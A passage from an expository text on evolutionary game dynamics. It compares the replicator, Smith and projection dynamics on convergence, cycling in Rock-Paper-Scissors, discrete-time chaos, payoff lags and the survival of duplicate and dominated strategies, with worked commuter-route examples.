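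where $\varepsilon > 0$ is the weight on direct comparison. The mean dynamic adds up switch rates, so the motion is the replicator motion plus $\varepsilon$ times the Smith motion. The sum in the definition of positive correlation adds up in the same way:

$$\sum_i F_i\dot x_i = \sum_{i,j} x_ix_j\,[F_j-F_i]_+^{\,2} + \varepsilon\sum_{i,j} x_i\,[F_j-F_i]_+^{\,2} .$$

The term with $\varepsilon$ is positive at every state that isn't a Nash equilibrium, so the hybrid's only rest points are Nash equilibria, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

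Jeng and Martins (2026), in *Learning in Large Populations With Anticipatory Payoffs*, use this rule with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ as an example of a close approximation to the replicator. Their general definition covers mixtures of imitation with pairwise comparison, with rules of the Brown–von Neumann–Nash type, or with both. At each revision, an agent follows one component rule, chosen with probability proportional to its weight. Any such mixture satisfies positive correlation and Nash stationarity as long as it isn't purely imitative.

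In the two-strategy game, setting $\varepsilon = 0.01$ only slightly shortens the time the share takes to rise from 0.01 to 0.99, from 9.19 to 8.42. Starting from zero, the hybrid reaches 0.99 after 9.12 units of time, whereas the replicator dynamic never leaves zero. The $\varepsilon$ term has the same effect as giving every strategy an additional 1 per cent of users to copy. On the commuting routes, with all rates multiplied by 0.01 as before, about 22 of the 10,000 drivers would switch to the empty route 2 in the first month by direct comparison alone. The route's share would reach 1 per cent after a little over three months.

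Agents following this hybrid need to know their own payoff and that of the strategy they are considering, but not population shares or averages. If the direct part used the Brown–von Neumann–Nash rule, they would also need to know the population's average payoff. Under either rule, agents must sometimes know the payoff of a strategy that nobody uses.

A small $\varepsilon$ makes such comparisons rare but no easier. They are the only source of movement at the non-Nash rest points of the replicator dynamic, so their accuracy matters most there. If all the drivers in the fourth row of the table wrongly believed that route 2 took 45 minutes, they would not switch routes under the hybrid rule either.

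## Convergence and cycling

In potential games, positive correlation is enough to determine the long-run behaviour of all three dynamics. The potential $V$ rises at the rate $\sum_i F_i\dot x_i$, which is positive whenever the population moves, so the population never returns to a state it has left. Sandholm proves that if the dynamic is Lipschitz continuous, every state a solution keeps approaching is a rest point. Lahkar and Sandholm prove the same for the projection dynamic, which Sandholm's theorem doesn't cover because the dynamic is discontinuous at the boundary.

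Under the Smith and projection dynamics, these rest points are Nash equilibria. Under the replicator dynamic, they may be only restricted equilibria. If all commuters start on routes 1 and 3, for example, the potential rises only to −29.0, at the state $(0.8, 0, 0.2)$. It reaches its maximum of −22.5 only if someone uses route 2 at the start.

### Contractive games

Many games have no potential, and convergence in them needs a different argument. For contractive games, it starts from the monotone cost condition in Smith's traffic model. Written in payoffs, the condition is that any two population states $x$ and $y$ satisfy

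$$\sum_i (y_i - x_i)\,\big(F_i(y) - F_i(x)\big) \le 0 .$$

A game is strictly contractive if the sum is negative for all pairs of different states, as with the three commuting routes. It is null contractive if the sum is always zero, as in zero-sum matching games such as standard Rock-Paper-Scissors.

Now let $x^*$ be a Nash equilibrium. No other mix of strategies does better than $x^*$ against the equilibrium payoffs, so $\sum_i (y_i - x_i^*)F_i(x^*) \le 0$. Adding this to the definition, with $x = x^*$, gives

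$$\sum_i (y_i - x_i^*)\,F_i(y) \le 0 \quad\text{for every state } y .$$

In the 60–30–10 state, the average drive takes 32.3 minutes. A few newcomers who chose routes in the equilibrium proportions, half on route 1 and half on route 2, would average 30 minutes. In a strictly contractive game, such newcomers get a higher average payoff than the population at every state except the equilibrium itself, which is therefore unique.

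### A function that falls for each dynamic

A Lyapunov function is a function of the population state that falls along every solution until the population reaches equilibrium. In contractive games, the Smith, replicator and projection dynamics each have their own Lyapunov function.

| Dynamic | Lyapunov function |
|---|---|
| Replicator | $\sum_i x_i^*\log(x_i^*/x_i)$, over the strategies used at $x^*$ |
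| Projection | $\sum_i (x_i - x_i^*)^2$ |
| Smith | $\frac12\sum_{i,j} x_i\,[F_j - F_i]_+^{\,2}$ |

The replicator's function is relative entropy. It is zero at $x^*$, positive elsewhere, and infinite if a strategy that the equilibrium needs has no users. Since the percentage growth rate of $x_i$ is $F_i - \bar F$, where $\bar F$ is the population's average payoff, relative entropy changes at the rate

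$$-\sum_i x_i^*\,(F_i - \bar F) = \sum_i (x_i - x_i^*)\,F_i ,$$

which is the newcomers' sum again, so it cannot be positive.

The projection dynamic's function is squared distance from the equilibrium. In the interior it changes at the rate

$$2\sum_i (x_i - x_i^*)\Big(F_i - \frac1n\sum_j F_j\Big) = 2\sum_i (x_i - x_i^*)\,F_i .$$

The average drops out because the deviations $x_i - x_i^*$ sum to zero. Apart from the factor of two, this is the same expression as for the replicator. On the boundary, the correction that keeps the population in the simplex can only bring it closer to the equilibrium, and two solutions closer to each other. In a contractive game, payoff differences can't drive two solutions apart either, so the distance between them never grows, which is why the game is called contractive.

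The Smith dynamic's function does not refer to an equilibrium at all. It is half the sum that proved positive correlation. To see why it falls, let $G_i = \sum_j [F_j - F_i]_+^{\,2}$ be the sum of squared gains open to a user of strategy $i$. The function is then $\frac12\sum_i x_iG_i$, and if payoffs are differentiable, it changes at the rate

$$\frac12\sum_{i,j} x_i\,[F_j - F_i]_+\,(G_j - G_i) \;+\; \sum_i \dot x_i\,\dot F_i .$$

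The first sum is the effect of agents changing strategy. They switch only to strategies with higher payoffs, from which smaller gains remain, so $G_j < G_i$ for every switch from $i$ to $j$. The second sum is the effect of changing payoffs, and it cannot be positive in a contractive game. The function therefore falls whenever anyone switches. Impartiality matters when extending this argument to other pairwise comparison rules, because if users of strategy $j$ responded to gains more strongly than users of strategy $i$, the quantity corresponding to $G_j$ could be larger than the one corresponding to $G_i$.

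These calculations lead to different conditions for convergence. The Smith dynamic converges to the set of Nash equilibria from every starting state, even if the game is only weakly contractive. The projection dynamic also converges from every starting state, but this is guaranteed only if the game is strictly contractive. For the replicator dynamic to converge, the game must be strictly contractive and every strategy used at the equilibrium must have some users at the start. Routes 1 and 2 must therefore have some commuters at the start, but route 3 can be empty. Sandholm notes that it is an open question whether other imitative dynamics converge in all strictly contractive games.

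The newcomers' inequality may hold only near $x^*$. If it is strict at every nearby state, $x^*$ is an evolutionarily stable state, a concept that goes back to Maynard Smith and Price in 1973. The replicator calculation then proves that a population starting close enough to $x^*$ returns to it. Sandholm's result for the Smith dynamic needs a slightly stronger condition, which among other things requires unused strategies to have strictly lower payoffs than those in use.

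### Standard Rock-Paper-Scissors

Standard Rock-Paper-Scissors is null contractive, so the newcomers' sum is zero at every state and doesn't move the population inwards. When Rock, Paper and Scissors have shares $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$, their payoffs are $(-0.1, 0.3, -0.2)$.

| | Change in $x$ | Growth rate of $x_Rx_Px_S$ | Change in squared distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | (−0.05, 0.09, −0.04) | 0 | −0.012 |
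| Projection | (−0.1, 0.3, −0.2) | −0.2 | 0 |
| Smith | (−0.18, 0.3, −0.12) | 0.04 | −0.048 |

The replicator dynamic keeps the product of the three shares constant. The product's percentage growth rate is the sum of the shares' growth rates, $-0.1 + 0.3 - 0.2 = 0$. This holds at every interior state because the three payoffs always sum to zero and the average payoff is always zero, since every win is someone else's loss. The projection dynamic instead keeps the distance from the centre constant, because $0.5 \times (-0.1) + 0.3 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times (-0.2) = 0$. Both populations circle the equilibrium forever, but their loops have different shapes. Sandholm and colleagues show that these loops are the level curves of the two Lyapunov functions.

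The Smith dynamic moves inwards by both measures. When Paper pays most and Scissors least, as here, its squared distance from the centre changes at the rate

$$6\,\big(x_S - \tfrac13\big)(x_R - x_P)(x_R - x_S).$$

This payoff ranking occurs only when Rock has more than a third of the population and the other two have less, so the first factor is negative and the others are positive. The other five rankings give similar expressions. The distance therefore falls at every state outside the centre, except at moments when two strategies tie for the highest payoff. But the rate is a product of three deviations from equality, so it becomes very small near the centre, and each halving of the distance takes roughly twice as long as the one before.

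Long-run averages do not reveal the difference. After a full replicator loop inside the triangle, each share is back where it started, so each strategy's payoff must have averaged zero over the loop. Rock's payoff is $x_S - x_P$, and the other payoffs have the same form, so the average shares must all be one third. This is the Nash equilibrium, although the population is never at it during the loop. The same holds for a projection loop in the interior.

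### When wins and losses differ

Suppose a win pays $w$ and a loss costs $l$. The game is "good" Rock-Paper-Scissors if $w > l$ and "bad" if $w < l$. The only Nash equilibrium is still the centre, and the newcomers' sum becomes

$$\sum_i \big(x_i - \tfrac13\big)F_i = -\frac{w-l}{2}\,D^2 ,$$

where $D$ is the distance from the centre. Good Rock-Paper-Scissors is therefore strictly contractive, and all three dynamics converge, the replicator from any interior state. With $w = 3$ and $l = 2$, the projection dynamic halves the distance every 1.4 units of time in the interior. If the two payoffs are exchanged, the distance doubles every 1.4 units until the population reaches the boundary. Near the centre, the Smith dynamic moves outwards at nearly the same speed, because all its flow weights are close to one third there.

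| | Good | Standard | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator (interior starts) | Converges | Loop that depends on the start | Approaches the three edges |
| Projection | Converges | Circle that depends on the start | One cycle, partly along the edges |
| Smith | Converges | Converges | Cycle inside the triangle |

In the bad version, a population starting exactly at the centre stays there, but all other populations behave as the table describes. Under the replicator dynamic, they pass ever closer to the corners and spend longer near each one, because the strategy that would do best there has almost no users left to copy. Under the Smith dynamic, agents can choose that strategy directly, so its share recovers sooner and the cycle stays away from the edges. Lahkar and Sandholm find that the projection dynamic's cycle alternates between the interior and the boundary.

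No choice of weights can guarantee convergence in every game. Sandholm describes Mismatching Pennies, a game for three populations in which each player chooses Heads or Tails and wants to differ from the next player in a circle. In its only equilibrium, everyone chooses each side half the time. Hart and Mas-Colell studied games like this one, with three populations and a single equilibrium that mixes all strategies. They proved that when protocols ignore the payoffs of the other populations, a rest point of the resulting dynamic is unstable except in borderline cases. All three switching rules ignore those payoffs, so choosing a different weight does not avoid the instability.

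### Revising in discrete steps

Random clocks spread revisions over time. If everybody revises at the same moments, for instance when annual contracts expire, the population moves in steps of length $\delta$ and may overshoot the equilibrium.

In *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, Falniowski and Mertikopoulos compare three discrete-time models that all become the replicator dynamic as $\delta$ shrinks to zero. Their game has two strategies, and each has a higher payoff when fewer agents use it. If $x$ is the share using strategy $A$, the payoffs are $F_A = \gamma_A(1-x)$ and $F_B = \gamma_Bx$. With payoffs scaled so that $\gamma_A + \gamma_B = 1$, the equilibrium share is $p = \gamma_A$ and the payoff difference $F_A - F_B$ is $p - x$. The replicator dynamic converges to $p$ from every interior state.

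| Discrete model | New share of strategy $i$ | Behaviour from interior states |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction in generations | $\dfrac{x_i(1+\delta F_i)}{1+\delta\bar F}$ | Converges for every $\delta$ |
| Pairwise proportional imitation | $x_i + \delta x_i(F_i - \bar F)$ | Converges if $\delta \le 2/[p(1-p)]$; can be chaotic above this |
| Exponential weights | $\dfrac{x_ie^{\delta F_i}}{\sum_j x_je^{\delta F_j}}$ | Converges if $\delta \le 2/[p(1-p)]$; chaotic for large $\delta$ unless $p = 1/2$ |

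The third model comes from machine learning, where the weights represent accumulated past payoffs. When $p = 1/2$ and the step $\delta$ exceeds 8, it ends up alternating between two states from almost every starting state. Under imitation, the step can't exceed the smaller of $4/p^2$ and $4/(1-p)^2$, or the population could leave the simplex. If $p$ is below 1/3 or above 2/3, imitation converges for every allowed step. Between those values, the equilibrium repels the population once $\delta$ passes the threshold, and for $p$ between about 0.444 and 0.556, the largest allowed steps produce chaos.

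Here, a system is chaotic in Li and Yorke's sense if there is an uncountable set of starting states such that the paths from any two of them come arbitrarily close together and move apart again infinitely often. At $p = 0.45$, the equilibrium loses stability at $\delta \approx 8.1$ under both imitation and exponential weights. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos detect cycles of length three, which imply chaos, at $\delta = 12.5$ for imitation and at about 55.5 for exponential weights.

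These steps are very large for agents who imitate each other. If each agent meets one other agent per step and copies a better-paid one with probability $\delta$ times the gain, the largest possible gain at $p = 0.45$ is 0.55, so a $\delta$ above about 1.8 would make some copying probabilities larger than one. The instability begins at more than four times that value. The population formula still makes sense there, because it multiplies the copying probability by the chance of a meeting, but it no longer describes one meeting per step.

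*The Emergence of Chaos in Population Game Dynamics Induced by Comparisons* (Bielawski, Cholewa and Falniowski, 2024) extends the analysis to all two-strategy games in which each strategy is the best reply to the other. For each such game, the paper constructs a chaotic rule based on imitation and another based on direct comparison, in which agents switch only to strategies with higher payoffs. When the equilibrium shares are unequal, the construction uses steps of length one.

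The direct rules satisfy the sign condition for pairwise comparison, but a larger gain from switching can lead a smaller fraction of users to switch. In an example with $p = 0.2$, all users of $A$ leave it when its share is 25 per cent. When its share is 40 per cent, only a quarter of them leave, although the gain is four times as large. Bielawski and colleagues acknowledge that such rules may be artificial.

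They therefore also modify pairwise proportional imitation, letting users of one strategy respond more strongly than users of the other. Suitable multipliers produce chaos in every game of the class once the step is large enough, but the chaotic set may be too small to notice. At $p = 0.25$, for steps between about 0.718 and 0.739 in their scaling, some starting states lead to the equilibrium and others to persistent irregular motion. Capping the response to large gains allows stronger responses near the equilibrium, which Bielawski and colleagues use to make it repel nearby states for every $p$.

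Smith's own rule cannot produce chaos in these games. Let $u = x - p$ be the deviation from equilibrium, with payoffs scaled as before. One step of size $\delta$ multiplies $u$ by $1 - \delta(1-x)$ if $x < p$, and by $1 - \delta x$ if $x > p$. Switching probabilities stay at or below one only if $\delta \le 1/p$ and $\delta \le 1/(1-p)$, so $\delta$ cannot exceed 2, and it can equal 2 only when $p = 1/2$. For every smaller step, both factors lie between −1 and 1, so the deviation shrinks each time. Bielawski and colleagues leave open whether Smith's rule can be chaotic in other games, but they expect that this would need a more complex structure.

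### Payoffs that respond with a lag

Payoffs may also respond late, because prices adjust slowly or drivers rely on old information. Kara and Martins represent this by giving payoffs their own differential equation, so that payoffs and the population form a feedback loop. Engineers analyse such loops using passivity. A system is passive if its stored energy never rises by more than the energy supplied to it, and connecting suitable passive systems gives a stable loop. Here "energy" is a mathematical quantity, such as a Lyapunov function.

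Mabrok (2018), in *Passivity Analysis of Replicator Dynamics and its Variations*, shows that the replicator dynamic is passive and "lossless", with relative entropy as the stored energy. Relative entropy changes by exactly the integral over time of $\sum_i (x_i - x_i^*)F_i$, so the dynamic dissipates no energy. Any damping must come from the payoffs, which provide it in good Rock-Paper-Scissors but not in the standard game. The Smith dynamic dissipates energy through switching, and this dissipation is the first sum in the derivative of its Lyapunov function.

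Kara and Martins cite stability results for Smith's rule and other impartial pairwise comparison rules. These results use a related form of passivity, based on rates of change, and cover contractive games and some versions of them with lagging payoffs.

Stability depends on the kind of lag. If agents respond to a running average of past payoffs that gives more weight to recent ones, with an average age of $\tau$, then even a small $\tau$ makes the centre of standard Rock-Paper-Scissors unstable under all three dynamics. Small deviations from the centre grow at a rate of about $3\tau$ under the Smith and projection dynamics and $\tau/3$ under the replicator dynamic. The Smith dynamic's inward motion is too weak near the centre to offset this growth.

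The commuters are less sensitive to such averaging. Near their equilibrium, with a Smith weight of 0.01, a deviation between routes 1 and 2 shrinks at a rate of 0.3 per month when commuters respond to current travel times. If they respond to a running average, traffic starts to overshoot once $\tau$ exceeds about 0.8 months, but the oscillations still die out. If they respond only to travel times from a fixed number of months ago, the oscillations grow once that delay exceeds about 5.2 months.

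## Duplicate and dominated strategies

Suppose a bus company runs red and blue buses on the same route, at the same speed and fare. A model that lists them as two strategies contains twins, which earn the same payoff at every population state. Since nobody gains by switching from one twin to the other, their shares change only when people switch to or from other strategies.

For twins $i$ and $k$, the three dynamics give

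$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Replicator:}\quad & \frac{d}{dt}\left(\frac{x_i}{x_k}\right) = \frac{x_i}{x_k}\,(F_i - F_k) = 0,\\
\text{Projection (interior):}\quad & \frac{d}{dt}(x_i - x_k) = F_i - F_k = 0,\\
\text{Smith:}\quad & \frac{d}{dt}(x_i - x_k) = -(x_i - x_k)\sum_j [F_j - F_i]_+ .
\end{aligned}$$

If 30 per cent of commuters take red buses and 10 per cent take blue ones, the replicator dynamic keeps the ratio at three to one, while the projection dynamic keeps the difference at 20 percentage points as long as every strategy is in use. Under the Smith dynamic, both colours gain the same number of passengers from worse alternatives, but each loses passengers in proportion to its share. The gap therefore shrinks whenever another strategy has a higher payoff than the buses. If driving is the only better option and its payoff is one unit higher, the gap halves every 0.69 units of time.

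### Splitting one strategy into two

Duplicate strategies also affect the rest of the population. In the example with shares $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$ and payoffs $(1, 2, 4)$, strategy 3 can be split into two copies, each played by 5 per cent of the population. This changes only the labels in the game.

Under the replicator dynamic, each copy grows at rate $0.05 \times (4 - 1.6) = 0.12$, so their combined rate is still 0.24. Under the Smith dynamic, each copy attracts as many agents as the original did, because the inflow $0.6 \times 3 + 0.3 \times 2 = 2.4$ doesn't depend on how many agents already use it. The combined rate doubles to 4.8. Under the projection dynamic, the unweighted average payoff rises from 7/3 to 11/4, since 4 now counts twice. Each copy grows at rate 5/4, and the combined rate rises from 5/3 to 5/2.

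| Total growth of strategy 3 | One label | Two copies | $k$ copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Smith, weight 1 | 2.4 | 4.8 | $2.4k$ |
| Smith, weight $1/n$ | 0.8 | 1.2 | $2.4k/(k+2)$ |
| Projection | 5/3 | 5/2 | $5k/(k+2)$ |

The third row uses the version of Smith's rule in which agents draw one strategy at random from the list. Splitting strategy 3 into two copies raises the chance of drawing it from 1/3 to 1/2, so its growth rises by half. The direction of motion also changes, because strategy 2, whose share was constant under the Smith dynamic before the split, now shrinks as its users have two copies of strategy 3 to switch to.

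Splitting strategy 1, the worst strategy, into two copies does not change the Smith dynamic with weight 1, because the same agents leave at the same individual rates. But the projection dynamic removes agents from each copy separately, so the total loss rises from 4/3 to 2.

In the two-exponent family $a_{ij} = x_i^{\,r}x_j^{\,s}$, the flow from $i$ to $j$ is proportional to $x_i^{\,r+1}x_j^{\,s}$. Splitting the origin $i$ is guaranteed to leave the total flow unchanged only if $r = 0$, and splitting the destination $j$ only if $s = 1$. The replicator dynamic is the only member of the family that meets both conditions. Smith's rule meets only the first, and the projection rule meets neither.

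### When the list of strategies means something

An imitator copies a person they meet, and the modeller's label for that person's strategy doesn't affect the chance of meeting them. Under the Smith and projection protocols, each listed strategy is a separate opportunity to switch. This makes sense when agents actually choose from a list, such as a directory of suppliers or the routes displayed by a navigation app. A firm listed in the directory under two names may well get more enquiries.

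It makes much less sense when the list depends only on how the modeller chose to record the strategies. A street grid of ten blocks by ten has 184,756 shortest routes between opposite corners. If the model lists each of them alongside a single motorway, a driver who picks uniformly at random from the list will almost never consider the motorway.

A modeller can undo the effect of splitting a strategy into two copies by adjusting the weights. Under Smith's rule, halving the weight on each copy as a destination restores the original total. Under the projection rule, halving the flow weights between each copy and the other strategies does the same. But the modeller then has to decide which strategies are copies, and for most real alternatives this is a matter of degree, as with two routes that differ by one side street.

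### Comparing similar strategies more often

Nested replicator dynamics represent degrees of similarity by sorting strategies into groups, which can contain smaller groups. Agents compare their strategy more often with others in the same group (Mertikopoulos and Sandholm, 2024, *Nested Replicator Dynamics, Nested Logit Choice, and Similarity-Based Learning*). An agent who meets someone with a higher payoff still copies them with a probability proportional to the gain.

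In the simple version used earlier, agents make half their comparisons within their own group and half with the whole population. If $\bar F_G$ is the average payoff in the group $G$ that contains strategy $i$, the percentage growth rate of $i$ is

$$\frac{\dot x_i}{x_i} = F_i - \tfrac12\bar F_G - \tfrac12\bar F .$$

A strategy therefore has to do well against its own group as well as against the population. Suppose strategies 2 and 3 of the example form a group with an average payoff of 2.5. Strategy 2 earns 2, more than the population average of 1.6, but its growth rate is $2 - 1.25 - 0.8 = -0.05$. Because of the grouping, users of strategy 2 compare themselves with users of strategy 3 more often (in 17.5 per cent of comparisons instead of 10), while users of strategy 1 compare themselves with users of strategy 2 half as often.

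Splitting a strategy changes nothing here if both copies stay in the same group, because the split affects neither average. The totals change if the modeller puts one copy in a different group. With routes 1 and 2 in a motorway group and route 3 on its own, route 3 grows at a total rate of 0.12. Moving half of its users to a copy in the motorway group raises the total rate to 0.18, because motorway drivers now compare themselves with that copy more often.

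The idea comes from the economics of discrete choice. In the 1970s, McFadden used a standard example, red and blue buses, to show that people may choose each of two similar options less often than a dissimilar one, even when all three are equally attractive. The nested logit rule, developed for such cases, divides choices first among groups of similar options and then within each group. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm prove that players who apply this rule to their strategies' accumulated payoffs follow the nested replicator dynamics.

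### A slightly worse twin

Now suppose the blue buses are always a little slower. Taking one is then strictly dominated, meaning that some other strategy earns more at every population state. Recognising this requires comparing the two payoffs in all states, but agents who follow the switching rules see only current payoffs. Whether they stop using the dominated strategy therefore depends on the dynamic.

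For the replicator dynamic, Akin proved in 1980 that they do. Let strategy $j$ dominate strategy $i$. Payoffs are continuous and the simplex includes its boundary, so the payoff difference has a smallest value $\delta > 0$. The ratio of the two shares then satisfies

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\frac{x_i}{x_j}\right) = \frac{x_i}{x_j}\,(F_i - F_j) \le -\delta\,\frac{x_i}{x_j}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{x_i(t)}{x_j(t)} \le \frac{x_i(0)}{x_j(0)}\,e^{-\delta t}.$$

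Since $x_j$ is at most one, $x_i$ must approach zero, provided the dominating strategy has some users at the start. If the payoff difference is always 0.1 and both strategies start with equal shares, the ratio $x_i/x_j$ falls to 1 per cent after 46 units of time.

The same argument covers a strategy that earns less than some mixture of others. If $y_j$ is the weight of strategy $j$ in the mixture, then $\log x_i - \sum_j y_j \log x_j$ changes at the rate $F_i - \sum_j y_jF_j$, which is negative. Many other imitation rules give higher percentage growth to higher-paid strategies, which is enough to eliminate strategies that a single other strategy dominates. Eliminating strategies that only a mixture dominates requires a stronger condition. Hofbauer and Weibull (1996), in *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies*, show that convex monotonicity guarantees elimination from all interior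 starting states. Under this condition, a mixture that earns more than a strategy must also have a higher average percentage growth rate. If growth rates depend only on current payoffs and violate the condition, dominated strategies survive in some games.

Nested replicator dynamics also eliminate strictly dominated strategies, but Mertikopoulos and Sandholm find that the speed depends on how similar the dominated strategy is to the one that dominates it. In the half-and-half version, if a strategy always earns 0.1 less than another in its group, the ratio of its share to the other's shrinks at a rate of 0.1. If each strategy forms its own group, half of all comparisons are with people who use the same strategy, so the rate is 0.05.

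Sandholm and colleagues attribute selection against dominated strategies to inflow-outflow symmetry, the property that a strategy's own share enters its inflow and its outflow in the same way. With this symmetry, the comparison between two strategies depends only on their payoffs. Under the replicator dynamic, the ratio of the dominated strategy's share to the dominating strategy's share always falls, while under the projection dynamic, the dominated strategy's share minus the dominating strategy's share falls as long as all strategies are in use.

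Under the Smith dynamic, strategies' growth rates relative to their current shares need not follow the order of their payoffs. Suppose the shares are $(0.6, 0.3, 0.09, 0.01)$ and the payoffs are $(1, 2, 4, 3.9)$, so strategy 4 is rarer than strategy 3 and slightly worse. The two gain users at similar absolute rates, 2.31 for strategy 4 and 2.40 for strategy 3. But relative to its current share, strategy 4 grows at a rate of 231, compared with 27 for strategy 3. Under the replicator dynamic, these relative rates would be 2.3 for strategy 4 and 2.4 for strategy 3, in the same order as the payoffs. If both strategies later do badly, the Smith dynamic takes more users from the one that has more. Strategy 4's lower payoff tends to reduce its share, but its rarity has the opposite effect.

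### How the boundary rescues a dominated strategy

The projection dynamic selects against a dominated strategy at every interior state, so it might seem that the strategy must disappear. Sandholm and colleagues prove otherwise with a four-strategy game that Berger and Hofbauer introduced in 2006. The first three strategies are bad Rock-Paper-Scissors, with 2 for a win and −3 for a loss. The fourth, Twin, is a copy of Scissors that always earns 0.1 less:

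$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -3 & 2 & 2\\ 2 & 0 & -3 & -3\\ -3 & 2 & 0 & 0\\ -3.1 & 1.9 & -0.1 & -0.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In one of their simulations, Twin starts with 32 per cent of the population and Scissors with 1 per cent. At first, Scissors replaces Twin as expected, and Twin dies out. But the swings between Rock, Paper and Scissors keep growing, and Twin returns. The population eventually follows a closed orbit, on which Sandholm and colleagues report that Twin's share varies between zero and about 0.359. (Retracing the orbit from the payoff matrix gives a slightly lower peak, about 0.351, but otherwise the same cycle.)

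One lap takes about 1.25 units of time. It can be taken to start when the population uses only Rock and Paper. As Paper spreads, Scissors becomes profitable and returns, and Twin follows almost at once. While both have users, Scissors' lead over Twin grows at a rate of exactly 0.1. This is slow compared with the cycle, so both reach large shares. Then Rock spreads, and both lose users at nearly the same absolute rate. Twin has slightly fewer, so it runs out first. Scissors keeps losing users until it is empty too, which erases its lead, and the lap repeats.

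Under the replicator dynamic, the falling ratio eliminates the dominated strategy because an interior solution never reaches the boundary, so the decline continues without interruption. The falling difference can't do the same under the projection dynamic, because its decline starts again from zero on every lap.

The orbit also attracts all solutions that start nearby. The proof relies on the dynamic being linear on each of the eight segments of the lap. Sandholm and colleagues solve the dynamic on each segment, approximate the points where segments meet to 16 decimal places, and bound the accumulated error at about $1.4 \times 10^{-13}$. An error this small doesn't matter, because the solution still reaches the edge where only Rock and Paper are in use. All solutions on the relevant stretch of that edge pass through the same starting point, so the orbit closes exactly.

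### Survival under continuous dynamics

The projection example requires the jump at the boundary, but dominated strategies can also survive without one. In *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011) prove that under every dynamic with the following four properties, there is a game in which a strictly dominated strategy survives from most starting states.

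| Condition | Smith | Replicator | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity: the motion is Lipschitz continuous in payoffs and shares | Yes | Yes | No |
| Positive correlation between growth and payoffs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nash stationarity: every rest point is a Nash equilibrium | Yes | No | Yes |
| Innovation: away from equilibrium, an unused best strategy gains users | Yes | No | Yes |

Smith's rule meets the first three conditions for the reasons given in earlier sections. It meets the fourth because an unused strategy gains users as soon as its payoff exceeds that of some strategy in use. The best response dynamic is not continuous, and it eliminates dominated strategies because nobody switches to them.

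For the Smith dynamic, the construction uses the twins from the start of this section. In bad Rock-Paper-Scissors, the population cycles around the centre instead of converging. It still cycles after an exact copy of Scissors is added, and the difference between the twins' shares shrinks to zero. At the centre, the twins together make up a third of the population, so each has a sixth when they are evenly split. Because the cycle goes around this point, the copy's share rises above one sixth on every lap.

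Hofbauer and Sandholm then reduce the copy's payoff by a small amount, which makes it strictly dominated. The motion depends continuously on payoffs, so a small enough penalty shifts the cycle only slightly. The copy's share therefore stays away from zero and repeatedly rises above one sixth. With a lopsided version of Rock-Paper-Scissors, they can replace one sixth with any number below one half.

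This game can't be used to prove the general theorem, because some dynamics with the four properties may converge in it. Hofbauer and Sandholm therefore design a three-strategy game, called hypnodisk, in which none of these dynamics converges. Near the centre, each strategy's payoff rises as more agents use it, so positive correlation drives the population outwards. Near the edges, popular strategies have lower payoffs, and the population moves inwards. In the ring between these regions, the incentives rotate gradually from one pattern to the other, and no state is a Nash equilibrium. Nash stationarity then keeps the population from stopping, so it circles in the ring forever.

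They again add a copy of the third strategy and then make it slightly worse. Without Smith's formula, they can't show that the two strategies' shares become equal, so they use the innovation condition instead. If the copy stayed unused, the population would still cycle through states where the third strategy is best. The copy would be equally good there, so it would have to gain users. It therefore keeps a positive share, and a small enough penalty doesn't eliminate it.

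### How large the penalty can be

These proofs work only for small penalties and give no bound on their size. Hofbauer and Sandholm use simulations to find how small the penalty must be in a Rock-Paper-Scissors game where a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −2, and an added copy of Scissors always earns $d$ less than Scissors.

| The copy's share keeps returning to at least | Largest $d$, Smith | Largest $d$, Brown–von Neumann–Nash |
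|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| 5 per cent | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| 1 per cent | 0.66 | 0.22 |

Under the Smith dynamic, a copy that always earns less than the original strategy, by a tenth of the difference between a win and a loss, can keep attracting a tenth of the population. This is because Rock or Paper players who are doing badly switch to the copy under Smith's rule even when it pays less than the population average, whereas under the Brown–von Neumann–Nash rule they switch to it only when it pays more than the average.

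A strictly dominated strategy can survive under the Smith or projection dynamic only if the population keeps changing, because any solution that converges does so to a Nash equilibrium, where nobody uses such a strategy. The commuters' game has a potential, so a route that is always slower than another eventually loses all its drivers under either dynamic. In the cycling games, payoffs keep changing, and the dominated copy often earns a higher payoff than most strategies even though it is never the best.

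Hofbauer and Sandholm acknowledge that agents who know a strategy is dominated should avoid it, but they argue that people in a large, complicated game may not be able to recognize one. This argument is more convincing for strategies whose payoffs take time to learn than for two buses on the same timetable.

### Imitation that is not exactly proportional

The replicator dynamic's elimination result is fragile. The dynamic keeps the ratio between exact twins' shares constant, so even a small penalty on one twin pushes the ratio of its share to the other's steadily towards zero. But any other influence on the ratio, even a slight one, can outweigh a small enough penalty. Hofbauer and Sandholm mix 90 per cent of the replicator rule with 10 per cent of Smith's in a bad Rock-Paper-Scissors game with payoffs of 1 and −1.1. Under this mixture, the shares of exact twins converge to each other, and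 a slightly worse twin survives.

Such mixtures are the hybrid protocols that removed the replicator's non-Nash rest points, but they also give up the guarantee that dominated strategies disappear.

Mertikopoulos and Viossat show that the guarantee can fail even when agents only imitate. Under the replicator rule, an agent considers a strategy with probability equal to its share. Suppose instead that agents want to find a new strategy, so an agent who meets someone with the same strategy tries once more, and gives up if the second person also uses it. A user of strategy 1 then considers strategy 2 with probability $x_2 + x_1x_2 = x_2(1 + x_1)$. Users of popular strategies try again more often, which makes them more likely to consider any given alternative and so favours rare strategies.

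Let two strategies have constant payoffs $u_1 > u_2 > 0$, and let agents copy the strategy they consider at a rate equal to its payoff. The flows in the two directions balance when

$$x_1x_2(1 + x_1)\,u_2 = x_1x_2(1 + x_2)\,u_1, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{u_2}{u_1} = \frac{1 + x_2}{1 + x_1}.$$

If strategy 2 earns 80 per cent as much as strategy 1, it ends up with a third of the population. If it earns two thirds as much, it ends up with a fifth, and it dies out only if it earns half as much or less. When agents are willing to meet up to $m$ people, strategy 2 survives if $u_2 > u_1/m$.

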